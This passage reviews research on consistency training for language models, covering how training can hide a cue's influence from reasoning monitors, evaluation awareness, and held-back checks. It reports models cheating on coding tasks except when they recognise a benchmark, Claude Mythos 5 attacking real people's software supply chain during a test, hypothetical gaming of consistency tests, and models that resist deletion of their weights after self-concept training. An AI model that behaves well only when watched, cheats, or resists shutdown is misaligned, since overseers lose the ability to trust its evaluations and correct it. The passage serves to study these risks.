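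After training, both models mentioned cues much less often, both the trained cue and, on average, the untrained ones. Control copies trained on the same kind of responses, but without cues in the prompts, mentioned cues about as often as the original models did, so the drop came from the consistency objective and not from further training in general. The danger that training hides a cue's influence is clearest in GPT-OSS-20B. BCT gave it no reliable protection against untrained cues on average, but still made it less likely to mention them.

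### Could chance explain the fall?

A model's answer can also switch to the cued option by chance, in which case the cue had no influence for the model to report. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rate includes such cases. Chance switches are probably common on questions this hard, since without a cue Llama got only 13% of them right and GPT-OSS-20B got 11%.

The verbalisation rate, meaning the share of switches to the cued option in which the model mentions the cue, could fall without the model becoming less open. Suppose 30 answers in 100 switch to the cued option, 25 because of the cue and 5 by chance. The model mentions the cue in 20 of the 25 switches caused by the cue and in none of the chance ones, so the rate is 20/30, or 67%. Training then removes four fifths of the cue's influence, so the cue causes only 5 switches, and the model mentions it in 4 of them. With the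 5 chance switches included, the rate is now 4/10, or 40%, although the model still mentions the cue in four fifths of the switches it causes.

This may explain some of the fall in verbalisation for the trained cue, since BCT reduced switching there. It is a weaker explanation for the untrained cues on GPT-OSS-20B, where switching did not fall significantly on average. The best evidence against it is that RMCT reduced switching on Llama's untrained cues about as much as BCT did, without a significant fall in verbalisation.

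The verbalisation measure is also lenient, because it counts indirect references that a monitor would probably miss unless it already knew the cue. Some of the mentions that BCT removed may therefore have been of little use to a monitor, so the practical loss may be smaller than the measured one. The researchers did not test a monitor directly, and they caution that they used only two small models and multiple-choice questions.

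### Matching rates instead of responses

RMCT avoids telling the model what to write. It works in four steps:

1. Take a question with and without the cue, and have the model write 128 responses to each version.
2. Classify each response by its outcome. In these experiments the score is 1 if the final answer is the cued option and 0 if it is not.
3. Work out the share of 1s for each version. The share on the clean prompt is the *reference rate*.
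4. Reward the responses to the wrapped prompt that would bring its rate closer to the reference rate, and update the model.

The reward for one response is:

reward = − (p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Here p is the rate on the wrapped prompt, p_ref is the reference rate, and T is the response's own score of 0 or 1.

Suppose a model picks option (B) in 70% of its responses when the user suggests (B), and in 40% when nobody does. The gap is 0.3. A response that picks (B) gets a reward of −0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.09, and a response that picks anything else gets −0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = +0.21. Training therefore makes (B) less common. At 50%, the gap is 0.1 and the rewards shrink to −0.05 and +0.05. At 40%, they are zero. Below 40%, the signs would reverse and training would push the model back towards (B), so training does not favour picking (B) less often than the model would without the suggestion.

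The reward depends only on the final answer. The response "The user suggests (B), but (D) is correct" gets a reward of +0.21, the same as a response that picks (D) without mentioning the user.

Equal rates do not prove that the cue has lost its influence. The model could still pick (B) 40% of the time if the user's suggestion made it accept (B) in some responses and reject it in others. The method also does not change the original 40% rate, even if (B) is wrong.

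Comparing outcomes lets the method work where no clean prompt exists or where two good responses can't have the same wording. For example, a developer may want a model to refuse harmful requests equally often in English and French. BCT would train it to answer a French request with an English response, whereas RMCT would compare only the refusal rates. The reference can also be the average rate over several prompts, but then good behaviour can get worse, because both versions in the example above would move towards 55%. Imran and colleagues describe an extra reward that holds the reference rate near its starting value, but they did not use it in their experiments, where the clean prompt was the reference.

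### What rate matching preserved, and what it cost

The table compares the two methods with the untrained models. "Fell" means a statistically significant fall.

| Model | Measure | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Switching, trained cue | Fell | Fell, but less |
| | Switching, untrained cues | Fell | Fell about as much |
| | Verbalisation, trained cue | Fell | No significant fall |
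| | Verbalisation, untrained cues | Fell | No significant fall |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Switching, trained cue | Fell | Fell, but less |
| | Switching, untrained cues | No significant fall | Fell |
| | Verbalisation, trained cue | Fell | Fell |
| | Verbalisation, untrained cues | Fell | No significant fall |

RMCT also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's switching in response to the planted earlier reply, the cue for which BCT had increased switching. Neither method clearly changed accuracy on the clean questions.

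The exception is the trained cue on GPT-OSS-20B, where verbalisation also fell after RMCT. Imran and colleagues point out that the method preserves mentions of the cue only if they are not too closely tied to the outcome. If nearly every response that discusses the argument also accepts it, penalising acceptance also makes discussion rarer. Chance switches may also have contributed, because RMCT reduced switching for this cue. With training on two kinds of cue instead of one, RMCT again reduced verbalisation somewhat, but much less than BCT did. More generally, Drori and colleagues showed in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025) that training only on outcomes can change what a model's reasoning reveals.

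RMCT needs far fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It reduced switching with as few as 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT sampled 256 responses for each question, or 16,384 in total, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT, half of which were general instructions. The researchers estimated that RMCT used about four times as much computation as BCT overall. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, RMCT also transferred best to untrained cues.

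The extra resources are probably justified for a developer who relies on reading the model's reasoning, for example to look for signs that it suspects it is being tested. If nobody reads the reasoning, BCT's side effect matters less, and its larger effect on the trained cue may matter more.

### When a model has to show its reasoning

Some cues are hard for a model to follow without showing it in its written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues also gave models hints that they had to decode, for example by working through an arithmetic expression. A model that can't do the calculation without writing it down has to do so where a monitor can see it. For most of the eleven models, the rate of hidden following for these hints was close to the rate at which they picked the same answer without any hint.

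This limits what BCT could hide, but the limit does not apply to a cue like "I believe the answer is (B)", which a model can follow without any calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. They regard this as a habit that training could remove, and the results for BCT suggest that training can weaken such habits even when it does not target them.

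### Training a model to admit the influence

Training can also make a model's reasoning more open about a cue's influence. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for stating that a cue changed its answer, and for not claiming an influence that did not exist. They run the model on a question with and without a cue. A second model then reads the question with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be more accurate about the cue. Training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

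They scored the monitor on how often it caught answers that a cue had changed and how often it correctly recognized answers that a cue had not changed. Training raised the combined score for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points, but it did not help with cues against an option rather than for one.

The method aims to make the model disclose a cue's influence, not to reduce it. A model trained this way may still defer to a supposed professor, as long as it says so. In the formula for hidden influence, the method raises the verbalisation rate, whereas BCT lowers both the following rate and the verbalisation rate.

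*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) provides further evidence that training can improve openness. After the training it describes, a model's reasoning on programming tasks more often described the strategy its program actually used. On safety tests, the reasoning became easier to monitor even though it was shorter, so the improvement there did not come from writing more.

RMCT's reward can be combined with others, so a developer could add a reward for accurate disclosure to try to train the model both to follow fewer cues and to mention the ones that still affect it. The developer would need pairs of prompts with and without the cue to tell when the cue has changed the answer.

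## Is consistency still evidence after a model has been trained on it?

A consistency test is attractive as an independent check because it needs no answer key and doesn't rely on a model's stated reasons, which BCT can make less revealing. But it is informative only if bad models fail it more often than good ones, and consistency training teaches both to pass.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this could cost. Call a model good if irrelevant cues don't sway it in ordinary use, and bad if they do. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. If a share g of good models and a share b of bad models pass the check, then after a pass:

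P(good) = g / (g + b)

The pass rates in this table are illustrative:

| | Good models that pass (%) | Bad models that pass (%) | P(good) after a pass (%) | P(good) after a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 30 | 76 | 7 |
| After training | 99 | 90 | 52 | 9 |

Before training, a pass raises the probability that the model is good from 50% to 76%. After training, a pass raises it only to 52%, because bad models pass nearly as often as good ones. A failure counts heavily against the model both before and after training.

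The calculation assumes that half the models are good even after training, so it leaves out any improvement the training makes. If training also turns some bad models into good ones, so that 70% are now good, a model that passes has a 72% chance of being good. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the belief that the training works, since the pass adds only two percentage points. The tester needs some other reason to hold that belief, because a check the model was trained to pass can't provide it.

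### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind *Goodhart's law*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. All four have a counterpart in consistency training:

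| Variant | What goes wrong | Counterpart here |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so top scorers are partly lucky | A developer keeps the most consistent of many training runs |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal breaks at extreme values | A model agrees with itself perfectly by always giving the same answer |
| Causal | The two are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal | Capable models are more consistent, but making a model consistent does not make it capable |
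| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | A model recognises a consistency test and behaves evenly only there |

The extremal variant has the clearest support, from the models that collapsed to one answer when researchers rewarded them for matching the majority vote. The adversarial variant is the most speculative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study it because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose, but warned that later models might be able to.

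How badly a measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measured score as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. Consistency scores may have this problem, because a useless model can get a perfect score.

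### Checks on models that had no training to pass them

Consistency tests have found real faults in models that had not been trained on those tests. Besides rotating boards, Fluri and colleagues had Leela Chess Zero evaluate 400,000 positions before and after its recommended move. The evaluation should barely change, because it already assumes the best play from both sides. In 0.2% of positions, it changed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master game, Leela rated Black's winning chances at 68% before its recommended move and 0% after it.

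Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so within this one engine, stronger play went with greater consistency. The failure rate also depended on how the testers chose positions, since an algorithm that evolved them to maximise inconsistency found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

The same was true of a small legal model that judged whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case seldom changed its verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts.

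GPT-3.5 did much better on bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave it the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but granted it when the suspect's record was worse. The rate is probably low because each case contained few facts, which lets a model apply a simple rule consistently even if the rule is legally wrong.

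They also ran an early test of whether improving one kind of consistency improves others. They asked GPT-4 to forecast events in several forms and counted violations larger than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they changed the instructions, as a cheap substitute for training:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Event and its opposite (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Bayes' rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 | 12.5 | 58.8 |
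| Work out the opposite question and answer both | 2.9 | 17.3 | 68.6 |
| Restate the question in a standard form first | 12.6 | 14.4 | 62.7 |

The second instruction nearly eliminated the violations it targeted, but the other two kinds became slightly more common. Each increase amounts to about five sets of questions, so both may be due to chance. With GPT-3.5, the same instruction reduced violations of Bayes' rule but increased those for paraphrases. The instruction showed no sign of improving consistency in general.

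### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how closely consistency tracks accuracy. They tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated from news articles. The researchers already knew the outcomes of all the questions, but the events happened after the models' training data ended.

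Their main measure treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. If a forecaster gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. The size of the guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, it is:

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but give almost 0.06 because errors matter more near certainty.

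The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for each of ten checks, so a high positive number means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column applies each rule to a forecaster that always says 50%.

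| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Market questions | News questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Rewordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| AndOr | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
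| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| ExpEvidence | P equals the weighted average of P given Q and P given not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Cond | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| CondCond | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

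For all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency was a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than general knowledge. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting, and that they tested few forecasters.

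The last column may explain why the checks differ so much. On the news questions, the three checks that the "always 50%" forecaster fails have an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, while the seven it passes have an average of 0.03. On the market questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41. Checks that a useless forecaster can pass seem to be less informative about other forecasters too. This comparison was made after the fact on a small sample, but the pattern fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and testers can easily screen a check before relying on it by seeing whether "always 50%" passes.

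### Making a forecaster consistent by force

Paleka and colleagues then optimised consistency directly. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its forecasts:

1. Take a question, such as whether a party will win an election, and generate a related one, such as whether it will fail to win.
2. Ask the model for both forecasts. Suppose it gives 50% and 60%.
3. Find the consistent forecasts that a trader would use to profit most from the inconsistent ones. Here they are about 45% and 55%.
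4. Report the adjusted forecast for the original question.

The method doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model forecasts 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the method gives the question about 55% and the first paraphrase about 65%, so the two still differ by about 10 percentage points. Applying the method to its own output up to four times reduced the inconsistency further.

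With GPT-4o mini as the base model, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the method used. When it used both negation and paraphrase, the forecasts improved on both. But the researchers saw no reliable improvement on other checks. Consistency and accuracy rose together across models, but making one model more consistent did not make it more accurate, which is the pattern causal Goodhart predicts. The researchers warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better.

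The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because it optimised only Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, and a model can pass all three by always answering 50%. It did not include Cond, the check that tracked accuracy best. Optimising a check that is hard to pass trivially might do more for accuracy.

### Consistent only where someone checks

The RMCT paper describes a worse possibility, *consistency training gaming*, in which a model appears consistent on the prompts used for training and testing but keeps its fault everywhere else. The paper argues that earlier training made the model sycophantic, for example because people gave higher ratings to responses that agreed with them. Consistency training pushes in the opposite direction but leaves that first pressure in place. If the first pressure is strong, the easiest way to satisfy both pressures may be to resist the user in prompts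 that resemble consistency training and agree with the user in all others.

This is a hypothesis, proposed without an experiment that demonstrates it. Its two versions differ in what the model has to be able to do. In the simpler one, the training fails to generalise, and the tests miss this because they resemble the training data. This has already happened. Gupta and colleagues found that four methods would have scored highly on a test with wrong cues at the start of the prompt, although most of the protection disappeared when the cue moved to the end. The other version requires the model to recognise that it is being trained or tested for consistency, and to act on this.

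A model could learn to be consistent only when it appears to be tested for consistency, even if it isn't scheming. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and this behaviour scores as well as being consistent all the time. The model must be able to distinguish tests from other situations, and there is now plenty of evidence that models can.

### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-world ones using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so the model represents the difference internally. Newer models also write about the possibility that they are being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December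 2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model believed it was in one, and a cautious model might raise the possibility anywhere. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

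A model that doesn't mention being tested may still suspect that it is. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for this question only if it changes behaviour. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this *evaluation invariance*, an invariance in which the cue is any sign of a test. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for violations. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal state appeared to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice,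 compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

In an informal experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in a programming environment with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's (57% to 53%). Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next most honest model. But it did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have a loophole. peralice did this work in a few days and calls it very tentative. A model that had gamed consistency training would show the same pattern,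 behaving well on tests of honesty and cheating elsewhere, though nothing suggests that consistency training caused it here.

Models don't always behave better when they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test made covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding awareness made it rarer. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed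 its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

These findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it nearly stated the test's purpose. If a model's behaviour depends more on its guess about the purpose than on knowing that it is being tested, a developer can't check for evaluation invariance by adding "this is a test" to a prompt, because a model could pass that check and still behave differently in use.

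### Training away the difference between tests and real use

The RMCT paper proposes using consistency training to reduce this gap, by matching a model's behaviour across prompts that look more and less like evaluations. BCT would suit this poorly because it needs a clean prompt to copy from, and no version of a test is certain to be free of signs that it is a test. BCT would also train the model to stop mentioning its suspicions that it is being tested, and those mentions are one of the best warnings developers have. RMCT avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

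The effect of consistency training depends on which behaviour is used as the reference. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 5% of tasks that look like tests and in 20% of tasks that look like real use. If the reference is its behaviour on the realistic tasks, training raises the rate on tests to 20%. The model is no safer, but the tests now measure the true rate, and the developer can use ordinary safety training to reduce it. If the reference is its behaviour on tests, training lowers the rate on the realistic tasks to 5%. That is better if the change carries over to actual use. But if the model can still tell actual use from an imitation, every measurement gives 5% while users continue to see 20%.

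RMCT's developers therefore favour using prompts that resemble real use as the reference. They suggest keeping both the original model and the retrained copy and giving them the same tests. If the original behaves much better than the copy, it may have been responding to signs of a test. The comparison can raise false alarms, because retraining may change other things, so they recommend it only for flagging cases that need a closer look. It can also miss cases, because the copy may have learned to behave consistently only across the kinds of prompt it was trained on.

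A model's suspicion that a test isn't real does little to excuse bad behaviour. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. This fits the table at the start of this section, where training removed most of a pass's value as evidence but very little of a failure's.

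### Held-back checks

Developers can respond by training on some consistency relations and keeping others for testing only. Since the model never learned to pass these *held-back checks*, passing them should mean as much as it did before training.

That is correct if training leaves the held-back check alone. What matters is how often bad models pass it *among those that already pass the trained check*. Suppose, as before, that 99% of good models and 90% of bad ones pass the trained check, and that 95% of good models also pass the held-back one:

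| Bad models that also pass the held-back check (%) | P(good) after passing both (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 78 |
| 60 | 64 |
| 80 | 57 |
| 95 | 52 |

In the first row, the held-back check has kept its full value. In the last, it adds nothing to the trained one.

Developers hope for transfer, but it can move a check down this table. When BCT reduces the effect of cues that were absent from training, it may have removed the underlying fault, or it may have taught the model a shortcut that satisfies both checks, such as ignoring everything a user suggests. Testing with a new kind of wrong cue can't distinguish these explanations, because the model would pass in either case.

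A held-back check is therefore most useful if the likely shortcut fails it. A model that ignores every suggestion will fail a check with correct suggestions on questions it is unsure about. A model that leans towards one letter, like the copy of Gemma that answered (D) on 54% of plain questions after RMCT, will fail when the examiner relabels the options. A forecaster that gives everything a 50% probability fails Cond. These checks are all close to the trained one in subject and wording, but they require the answer to change where the shortcut would keep it the same.

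It also helps to test on cues that differ more from the training data. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran and colleagues kept the planted earlier reply out of both training and the experiments they used to choose training settings. BCT made GPT-OSS-20B follow this cue more often, and tests using only cues closer to the training data would have missed that harm.

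Held-back checks also become weaker evidence when a developer uses them repeatedly. Suppose a training recipe produces only bad models, each with a 30% chance of passing. If the developer runs it five times, the chance that at least one model passes is 83%. A good recipe would almost certainly produce a pass too. So if the developer reports only that at least one run passed, the probability that the recipe is good rises from 50% to 55%, rather than to 76% as it would after a pass on a single run. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without any training on the checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to get new checks, which are to draw them at random from a large set or to have a second model generate ones that the first is likely to fail. If the generated checks are then used for training, as they propose, testers will need different checks for evaluation.

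Testing a relation that was held back from training doesn't help if the model recognises consistency tests in general. A developer then needs evidence that doesn't come from tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and real use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. When a developer monitors real use, there is no test for the model to recognise, but this catches only faults that are visible to the monitor.

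### What a sound test would record

An outsider can judge a pass only if the developer has recorded how it came about. Much of what follows comes from the practice of Gupta and colleagues and of Imran and colleagues:

- Which relations went into training, which stayed out, and what result the developer expected for each. Gupta and colleagues wrote their predictions in a file that they could add to but not edit.
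- Every training run, the rule for choosing among runs, and each occasion on which someone looked at the held-back results. Imran and colleagues pooled three learning rates so that they could not pick the most flattering one.
- The clean and wrapped answers separately, with accuracy on a labelled sample. The disagreement rate alone doesn't reveal which of the two has moved.
- Switches towards the cue and away from it, counted separately, since the two can cancel out in the overall rate.
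- A control copy with the same training but no cues.
- How the tester read the answers. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a response disagreed with the full response on up to a fifth of prompts, and that a routine step in saving the trained models changed the results of 48 out of 51 by more than a tolerance they had set beforehand.

The most useful entry would be the share of bad models that pass, because the Bayesian calculation needs it. Developers can estimate this share by putting several model organisms through the same consistency training and counting how many still have their fault but pass the held-back check. If 6 out of 20 do, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. If good models pass 95% of the time, a pass would then raise the probability that a model is good from 50% to between 64% and 89%.

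The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted fault resembles the one the developer fears. The model organisms that Africa and Mani built misbehaved openly, so their pass rates would be weak evidence about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. To estimate that risk, someone would have to build organisms that game consistency tests and measure how many the held-back checks catch.

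## Should developers make consistency a general training goal?

Researchers disagree about how widely developers should use consistency training. Pres and colleagues want developers to optimise models for consistency in general, across many kinds of relation. Africa and Mani would use it only under certain conditions, which concern the model's faults before training and how it is tested afterwards. Imran and colleagues would, for now, train only a copy of the deployed model for consistency and use that copy as a warning system. The two cautious positions are not fully independent, because David Africa is an author of both papers.

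### One objective for many faults

Pres and colleagues apply their argument about scoring one response at a time to failures that have little to do with sycophancy. For example, a model that learns that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, but training on the first statement doesn't check how the model responds to the second.

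They doubt that more data will fix such faults, since developers have already used most of the easily available text and the faults remain. For sycophancy at least, this fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no significant improvement since 2024.

The position is narrower than the word "general" suggests. Pres and colleagues do not want perfectly consistent models, and they accept that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should adapt to context. What is general is the objective, which stays the same whatever the relation:

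maximise L + λ · E[ φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) ]

Here φ is 0 if the responses y₁ and y₂ to the prompts x₁ and x₂ satisfy the relation, and −1 if they violate it. L is an ordinary objective that scores single responses, and λ sets how much consistency counts. (They also describe a strict version that allows no violations, and one that moves the model towards the nearest behaviour that satisfies the relation.)

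L is meant to rule out trivial solutions. Suppose a model gets 80% of clean questions and 50% of wrapped ones right, and its answers to the two versions differ 30% of the time. If L is average accuracy and λ is the weight on the inconsistency penalty, the model scores 0.65 − 0.3λ. A model that always answers "A" scores 0.25, and one that gives its clean answers to both versions scores 0.80, which is the highest of the three at any weight. But if λ is above about 1.3, always answering "A" also scores higher than the original model, so training could still move towards it.

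If L instead measures how close the model stays to a reference copy of itself, it also penalises always answering "A", but it does not train the model to correct the copy's errors.

In the boldest part of their proposal, Pres and colleagues suggest that training on many relations might teach a model to respect new ones, just as instruction tuning teaches models to follow kinds of instruction they never saw in training. The results so far are discouraging. BCT on user suggestions did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent across paraphrases, and the forecasting method of Paleka and colleagues did not reliably improve results on the checks it left out. However, those experiments used only one to three relations, so they do not fairly test training on a broad mixture.

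Critics could also say the proposal just replaces one difficulty with another, because someone now has to specify the relation. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses agree is easier than writing the right response. That is true of the helium question but less so of political framing, where people dispute which prompts are equivalent.

### Matching self-descriptions to conduct

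Pres and colleagues extend the idea to a model's descriptions of itself. For example, a model's description of the kinds of request it refuses should predict how it responds to them. Developers can train for this by correcting either the description or the behaviour.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, turned this into a training method. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B says that it won't respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but then writes an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. The method works as follows:

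1. Ask the model how it handles a class of requests, and record the rule it states.
2. Separately, give it a request from that class and record its response. It doesn't see the rule.
3. Have a judge score whether the rule fits the response.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make rules that fit more likely, or responses that fit, or both.

The clearest test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model learned to produce realistic flips for every coin, but the researchers told it the bias of only half of them. They rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips on 40 of the other coins, and tested it on the remaining ten. The match between stated biases and flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model that had learned the correct biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are a small sample, but the result suggests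 that a model can learn to report something about its own behaviour without being told the answer.

In the second test, on safety, the researchers trained on 756 requests and used the model itself as a jury whose members followed rival ethical theories. Training the descriptions raised an outside model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. The significance of this gain depends on how often the trained model refuses, because the outside model can do well by always predicting the more common outcome. Training the behaviour cut failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without a substantial increase in refusals of harmless ones.

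As with BCT, the result depends on whether training changes what the model says about its behaviour or the behaviour itself. If it changes only what the model says, the model can become consistent by admitting that it writes discriminatory arguments on request, while still writing them. The admission helps an auditor but doesn't make the model safer. If training changes the behaviour to match the model's stated rule, the result is only as good as that rule, which people would have to check.

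### How well models know their own behaviour

Without consistency training, models' descriptions of themselves are of little use. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict how often it would show the behaviour being tested. For example, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer in each school subject when a user pushed back, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject.

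| What the prediction used | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little specific knowledge of themselves. When they estimated rates of harmful behaviour from a description, they also gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

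Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved the models' narrow predictions about themselves, but it changed their behaviour too, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before fine-tuning.

That problem may be avoidable. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if a cue were removed. The training explanations described the model's behaviour before training, and a penalty limited how far that behaviour drifted, though it still changed a little. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on multiple-choice questions and 63% of the time for refusals, even though it had trained only on explanations of the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations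 fitted the old behaviour better.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. Guo and colleagues asked about one prompt at a time, while Blandfort and Pawar asked mostly about rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar found that training on single prompts did not improve the model's answers about those rates. So a model can learn to report how a cue in its prompt affects its answer. There is much less evidence that it can learn to describe its general character, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

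### Would a stable self-model help or hinder oversight?

Pres and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to their proposal. A model that has to be consistent across many contexts, and with its own descriptions, could store a huge number of separate associations between prompts and responses, but it would be simpler to represent what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it. A model with such a *self-model* could apply what it has read about AI training and testing to its own situation. If its goals were bad, it could then anticipate oversight and behave well only when watched.

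Nobody has tested whether consistency training produces a self-model, so the first step of the argument is speculation. There is some evidence for a later step, that a model's self-conception affects how it reacts to being changed. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process now running. The training data contained no preferences or value judgements. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before training. Models trained on the other four self-conceptions rejected the operation that would end the "self" between 8 and 52 points more often.

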